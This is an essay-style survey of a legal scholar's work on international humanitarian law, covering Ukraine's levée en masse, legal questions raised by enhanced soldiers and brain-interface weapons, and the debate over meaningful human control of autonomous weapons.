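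Governments have been reluctant to create new institutions even for themselves. After consultations from 2011 to 2015, Switzerland and the ICRC proposed a regular meeting of the parties to the Geneva Conventions. Gillard reports in *Promoting Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that the states did not accept the proposal. In *Seventy Years of the Geneva Conventions*, Chatham House considered new treaties unlikely and recommended measures including domestic legislation and work with armed groups. This supports Kleffner's choice to look at what might change behaviour under existing law.

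He could apply this to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A *levée en masse*, under IHL, is a group of civilians who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader without time to organise into regular units. The category exists only in international armed conflicts. Its main effect, according to *Levée en Masse in Ukraine* in Articles of War, is to give these fighters prisoner-of-war status and immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. To qualify, they have to carry their arms openly and respect IHL.

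Many civilians who take up arms against an invader may not know what the law of armed conflict (LOAC) requires. Kleffner raised this problem in *Ukraine's Levée en Masse and the Obligation to Ensure Respect for LOAC*, published on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War, on 14 April 2022. He asked whether someone with a hunting rifle would know that the expanding bullets hunters commonly use are illegal in war, or know how to treat a wounded Russian soldier. A 2021 report had found no significant government initiatives to teach the Ukrainian public this law, although the Ukrainian Red Cross had made serious efforts.

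The Geneva Conventions oblige a state to respect IHL and to "ensure respect" for it. Kleffner reads the second obligation as a duty to do what can reasonably be expected in the circumstances, and one that extends to the population under the state's authority. Ukraine could not train everyone in a few weeks, but it was already mobilising people through social media and could use the same channels to explain the rules and warn of the consequences of breaking them. He also recommended giving the volunteers a command structure and discipline, and turning them into regular units as soon as possible. A law on national resistance had come into force on 1 January 2022, less than two months before the invasion, so Ukraine had not had time to implement it fully.

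The post offers no evidence that these volunteers were committing violations. Kleffner infers a risk from their lack of training, which is reasonable, though two years earlier he had questioned how well training works. His advice on command and discipline is probably stronger, because it does not depend on civilians remembering legal rules under fire. Ukraine's defence ministry later published a voluntary report on how it implements IHL, which *Ukraine’s New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* discusses in Articles of War.

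In a March 2022 interview with the Swedish Defence University, Kleffner said without qualification that all other states, including Sweden, must use their influence to ensure that the warring parties respect IHL. He was more cautious in the blog post, published about two weeks later, where he called this side of the duty "more controversial" and discussed only Ukraine's obligations.

His later talks return to compliance and to the boundary between war and peace. The draft programme for the Swedish Defence University's *1st Nordic symposium on the Law of Armed Conflict*, in May 2025, lists his talk, "Lessons for LoAC compliance", on a panel with a criminologist, a Malawian brigadier general and a legal adviser from the British Red Cross. This mix of speakers resembles the one he had called for in 2020. The 2026 round table at Uppsala University, which listed him as a keynote speaker, was about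 the difficulties that sabotage, cyberattacks and influence operations create for states with separate rules for peacetime emergencies and war.

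## Enhanced soldiers, cyber operations and autonomous weapons

Kleffner's work focused more on technology after he moved to Stockholm. As part of this, he gave talks between 2009 and 2012 on dazzling lasers, weapons development and automated weaponry. In September 2010 he helped to organise a conference in Stockholm on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. He spoke about how the treaty relates to the general principles of IHL.

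Kleffner soon spent more of his time on cyber operations. His CV lists him as a member of the international group of experts that wrote the first edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, and as a contributor to the second. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn had invited the group to set out how existing international law applies to cyber warfare. The manual does not bind states, and because it is a group's work, it is weak evidence of any one member's views. In March 2012 Kleffner spoke in Berlin on state responsibility in cyberspace, including attribution, which he later examined in relation to armed groups.

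### What counts as an enhancement

Kleffner's views on enhanced soldiers are much better documented. *Soldier 2.0* (Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, 2016) defines human enhancement as giving people an ability beyond the normal human range, or beyond what they could otherwise do. The enhancement must be built into the body, or worn or connected so closely that it has a similar effect.

The article divides enhancements into biochemical, cybernetic and prosthetic ones. Biochemical enhancements are drugs such as modafinil, a narcolepsy treatment that keeps healthy people awake and alert. The American and French forces have approved its use. Cybernetic enhancements connect the brain to a machine. Electrodes in the brain or on the scalp pick up brain signals, and a computer turns these into commands, for example to steer a drone. Prosthetic enhancements include artificial limbs, implants that sharpen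 eyesight, and exoskeletons. The article leaves out genetic changes as too speculative.

### When an enhancement needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, requires parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The United States has not joined the treaty but carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy.

Whether an enhancement needs a review therefore depends on definitions. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner take several of their definitions from a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, which Kleffner was helping to revise at the time. A weapon is something used in combat that can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. "Means of warfare" is a broader term that includes weapon systems and the equipment used directly to deliver force. Methods of warfare are the ways forces fight.

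Under these definitions, a modafinil tablet is not a weapon, because it does nothing to the enemy. An artificial arm that fires ammunition or works as a stun gun may well be one. A brain interface that a soldier uses to operate armed drones is a means of warfare, because it is part of a weapon system. An enhancement can also become a method of warfare if it is an integral part of how an army attacks, so a stimulant might need a review if commanders planned an offensive around troops who could go three nights without sleep.

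Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner argue that the soldier is not a weapon in any of these cases, because the capacity to harm lies in the technology, which lawyers can still separate from the person using it. They accept that separating the two may become harder.

Here they disagree with Mehlman (2013), who wrote the report *Enhanced Warfighters* with Patrick Lin and Keith Abney. Lin (2013) gave a plain "Yes" to the question in his title, *Could Human Enhancement Turn Soldiers Into Weapons That Violate International Law?* According to Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, the three argued that the only way to avoid a slippery slope is to regard all soldiers as weapons, enhanced or not. Critics reply that this reduces people to instruments. It would also do little to help apply Article 36, which is about new weapons, because ordinary soldiers are not new.

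Lin and his co-authors are right that the boundary is hard to draw. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?* quotes Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja, who draw it at human agency. They say a soldier on drugs remains a person with free will, but one whom technology had turned into a "mere automaton" could count as a weapon. They go further than Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner by regarding a robotically enhanced soldier as a means of warfare if the soldier is integrated with a weapon to any extent.

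### Reviewing a brain interface

Suppose an army implants a brain interface in a sergeant so that she can control armed drones. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner would require a weapons review of the interface. The result of the review would depend on how the interface works. Koecke examines that question using the example of a remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun.

With an "active" interface, the sergeant looks at the camera feed, chooses a target and imagines pressing a button with her right hand. The computer recognises the signal and fires the weapon. Koecke considers this lawful because the sergeant can hesitate, look again and weigh the risk to civilians just as well as someone operating any other remote-controlled weapon can.

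A "reactive" interface shows the operator a rapid series of images and picks up her brain's response to a target. The response comes about 250 to 500 milliseconds after she sees the image, before she is aware of it, and the weapon fires at once. She can disconnect from the system but cannot stop a particular shot. Koecke concludes that reactive interfaces are unlawful because the operator cannot ensure that her attacks distinguish between fighters and civilians or avoid excessive civilian harm. In a 2017 study that Koecke cites, participants had to engage people carrying guns and spare those without. Median error rates ranged from 5 to 12 per cent, depending on the set-up.

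Koecke argues that an army should not approve the system just because the sergeant's subconscious choices nearly always match her considered ones in a simulator, since testing cannot rule out cases in which she would have held her fire had she been able to think. But soldiers who have time to think also make mistakes, as Koecke acknowledges, and an error rate means little unless it is compared with theirs. The objection is stronger for proportionality, because deciding whether a target is worth the likely civilian deaths requires judgement, whereas spotting a gun requires recognition. It is doubtful that anyone can make such a judgement unconsciously in half a second.

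Koecke also treats the sergeant as part of the means of warfare, although she remains a combatant. Koecke argues that an enemy who captured the drone system could not use it without her brain, whereas a captured rifle can be fired by anyone. This is not very convincing, because a rifle with a fingerprint lock also works only for its owner, and nobody would call the owner part of the rifle. Koecke is right, however, that reviewers have to test the operator and machine together, but they can do that without reclassifying her.

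The debate now extends to artificial intelligence. Mahaseth (2026), in *Means Methods and Machines Classifying Tech Enabled Terror Under IHL and ICL*, asks when AI systems and biological enhancements count as weapons, means or methods, and how Article 36 applies to something partly human and partly technological.

### Weapons used against enhanced soldiers

An enemy will look for ways to stop an enhanced soldier. IHL prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm than a legitimate military aim requires. Lawyers disagree about whether to judge a weapon by all the effects it may have or by what its makers intended. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner judge a weapon by its intended design and normal effects. On that test, a weapon built to stop enhanced soldiers could be lawful even if it would cause an ordinary soldier needless suffering.

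In *Are All Soldiers Created Equal?*, a 2021 reply, Shereshevsky compares such reasoning to an argument made at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where a British delegate defended expanding bullets on the ground that "savages", unlike Europeans, kept charging after ordinary bullets had hit them. Shereshevsky's main objection is the practical one that troops could not limit such a weapon to enhanced soldiers, who do not have to wear anything that identifies them. Many enhancements also do not affect pain. A soldier with sharper eyesight, for example, suffers from a wound as much as anyone else.

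This is a good argument against a more destructive bullet, but it does not cover every countermeasure. A device that overloads brain implants, for example, would harm only people with implants. If the sergeant's chip is military equipment, the enemy might compare the device to an anti-tank weapon, which may lawfully injure a crew more severely than a weapon meant for infantry because destroying the tank justifies the injuries. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner object that if a device necessarily causes brain damage when used as planned, its makers can hardly say they designed it only to destroy electronics. They still think the damage may be lawful if overloading the chip is the only way to remove the threat. That will seldom be the case, since the enemy may shoot her instead, unless she is out of reach, as drone operators often are.

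A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but it protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner conclude that it is unlikely to protect a soldier with enhanced vision, and certainly does not cover one with an optical implant or telescoping contact lenses. Shereshevsky replies that the protocol's purpose was to prevent permanent blindness and that the drafters were probably thinking of binoculars, not altered eyes. The wording supports Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, because it is hard to read "unenhanced" as including enhanced vision. States that want to protect these soldiers would do better to amend the protocol.

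### Captured soldiers

The Third Geneva Convention, which protects prisoners of war, prohibits all coercion to obtain information. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner argue that this rules out giving a prisoner oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding, to make him trust his interrogators. Captors also may not experiment on prisoners, but some new medical technology could benefit prisoners. The convention requires monthly medical inspections using the most efficient methods available, which might one day include tiny diagnostic devices inside the body.

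An enhanced prisoner may also depend on drugs or maintenance that the captor cannot provide. The convention requires the repatriation of prisoners who are seriously ill or whose fitness has gravely diminished. Doctors who do not know how fit a prisoner was without his enhancement may think he is in serious decline when he loses it. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner would not repatriate him if he has only become an ordinary healthy soldier. If the sergeant's implant would cause lasting damage without maintenance, and the camp could not provide it, her captors would have to transfer her to a hospital that could.

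Harrison Dinniss developed this analysis in a later chapter. In Opinio Juris' *New Technologies Symposium* (2019), Liivoja largely agreed with the chapter and described two reservations, both about the treatment of detainees, as "hair-splitting".

Sleep deprivation is more disputed. The European Court of Human Rights has recognised it as inhuman and degrading treatment, but the court judges severity partly by the effects on the victim. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner therefore suggest that an enhancement that reduces the need for sleep "may call into question" this classification, at least for how long a captor may keep such a soldier awake. Shereshevsky at one point describes them as arguing that the treatment will likely not count as inhuman, a stronger claim than they made.

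Shereshevsky proposes that the law should take individual differences into account only to increase a prisoner's protection. Youth or illness can make treatment unlawful that a healthy adult might have to accept, but unusual resilience should never permit harsher treatment. Courts have used such factors almost exclusively to extend protection. Interrogators also have an interest in overestimating what a prisoner can bear, and they will rarely know exactly what an enhancement does. Harrison Dinniss herself later warned that captors might overestimate a soldier's resilience.

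The one-directional approach is the safer rule for people holding prisoners, although Shereshevsky admits that it seems intuitive to treat an act as less grave if the victim suffers less. Kleffner had already been considering whether the law should vary with a party's abilities. In November 2014 he spoke to an International Law Association study group about "common but differentiated standards" for enemies with very unequal military capabilities. But that idea concerns a party's duties, and a state can accept stricter duties for well-equipped armies without reducing any prisoner's protection.

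### Consent and bodily integrity

Enhanced soldiers may also need protection from their own state. Joining the army does not cancel a person's human rights, though the state may restrict some for military reasons. The prohibitions of torture and of medical experiments without free consent allow no exceptions. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner conclude that soldiers have a stronger right to refuse an experimental enhancement than one approved by the national medicines authority, and that approved enhancements may become as routine as vaccinations before deployment.

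States have also responded differently to soldiers who refuse vaccination. In 2003 about forty Australian service members refused anthrax injections on their way to the Middle East. Australia sent them home without disciplining them, but other states have punished soldiers who refused. The US Air Force put less direct pressure on pilots to take the stimulant Dexedrine. Its consent form stated that taking the drug was voluntary but that pilots who refused might be grounded. This threat to their careers makes it doubtful how freely pilots who signed the form consented.

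The problem also arises when soldiers leave the forces. The army may regard an implant as its property, but the soldier's brain may have adapted to it, and removing it could cause neurological damage. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think removal could violate the soldier's bodily integrity and in severe cases amount to inhuman treatment. A replacement has to work about as well as the original, and they say a veteran who had a mind-controlled arm with a sense of touch should not get a mechanical claw.

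### Guilt when an enhancement impairs free will

Suppose one of the sergeant's drones kills a family in a farmhouse. Under the Rome Statute, she is normally guilty of a war crime only if she acted with intent and knowledge. If she recognised the family as civilians and deliberately fired at them, the interface does not affect her guilt.

If someone hacked a soldier's enhancement, she has a defence similar to that of a person whose body moved involuntarily. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner describe an experiment at the University of Washington in which a researcher sent signals over the internet to move the hand of a colleague elsewhere on campus. An enhancement can also affect what a soldier knows. If software had removed children from her view as irrelevant detail, she might not have known that civilians were there.

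Intent is harder to prove with the reactive interface, because the soldier's brain triggered the shot without her deciding to fire. The prosecution could argue that she knew the risk when she switched the system on. But for unintended consequences, the statute requires her to have known that the system would kill civilians in the ordinary course of events, and knowing that it sometimes errs is not enough. Her commanders may be easier to convict. Shereshevsky expects the data passing between enhanced soldiers and their superiors to increase the number of cases in which a commander should have known about a crime.

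Soldiers who commit crimes while on enhancement drugs might plead intoxication. The Rome Statute excuses people whose intoxication destroyed their ability to understand that an act was unlawful or to control their conduct. The defence fails if they took the substance voluntarily and knew, or disregarded the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner doubt that taking a pill is always voluntary in a military hierarchy. They also read the defence as covering only substances from outside the body. A surge of adrenaline might therefore help a soldier's defence if it came from an injection, but not if an enhancement had made her own glands produce it.

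Complete loss of control will be rare, and a soldier is more likely to argue that an enhancement impaired her judgement. In 2002, after a ten-hour night patrol over Afghanistan, an American F-16 pilot dropped a bomb on Canadian soldiers during a firing exercise, killing four and wounding eight. He and the other pilot involved said in their defence that superiors had told them to use amphetamines. The military rejected this defence and held both responsible for breaking procedures and the rules of engagement. At the International Criminal Court, substantially diminished mental capacity can reduce the sentence but does not lead to an acquittal.

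The state may be responsible even if the sergeant is innocent, and even if she acted against orders. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner make an exception for obligations that depend on a state of mind. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and they argue that if an enhancement had destroyed the soldiers' capacity to form that intent, no one could establish the state's breach. That conclusion does not follow, because the officials who planned the killings could have had the intent. If only the soldiers' intent counted, a government could escape responsibility by drugging its troops. The exception would matter less in the farmhouse case, because a state can breach its duty to take precautions without anyone intending to kill civilians.

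Enhancements could also prevent crimes. Fear and information overload contribute to unlawful or mistaken attacks, and American officials blamed overload in part for a helicopter attack that killed 23 Afghan civilians. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think states need not acquire technology that would reduce such mistakes, but must use it where feasible if they have it. They are warier of drugs that suppress empathy, because a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy and a minute later have to treat his wounds. Someone who has lost the capacity for compassion may be unable to make that change.

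### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Kleffner's involvement with the subject dates from at least 2012, when he gave a paper on automated weaponry at a workshop on unmanned military vehicles. In 2017 he was an examiner of Timothy McFarland's doctoral thesis at Melbourne on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict. According to his CV, he also belonged from 2015 to 2018 to the expert group that revised the air and missile warfare manual as the *Oslo Manual* (2020). The group adopted the manual's rules by consensus, and the drafting committee alone is responsible for the commentary, so neither the rules nor the commentary are evidence of his personal position.

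Much of the debate is about "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep a minimum of control over which targets a weapon attacks. By 2016 governments were holding expert meetings on it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that Kleffner's 2010 conference had examined. The phrase does not appear in Additional Protocol I, and Koecke finds no agreement on what it requires. Most scholars want a person to at least supervise each decision to attack and be able to intervene. Others think careful design and testing can be enough. In 2017 the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that because the rules on attacks are addressed to the people who plan, decide on and carry them out, these people must keep some control over their weapons.

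Koecke applies the same standard to the reactive brain interface, although it has a human operator throughout. With an autonomous weapon, it is at least obvious that no soldier chose the target. With a reactive interface, the records would show a trained sergeant at the controls, and investigators could easily blame her for a shot she had no chance to stop.
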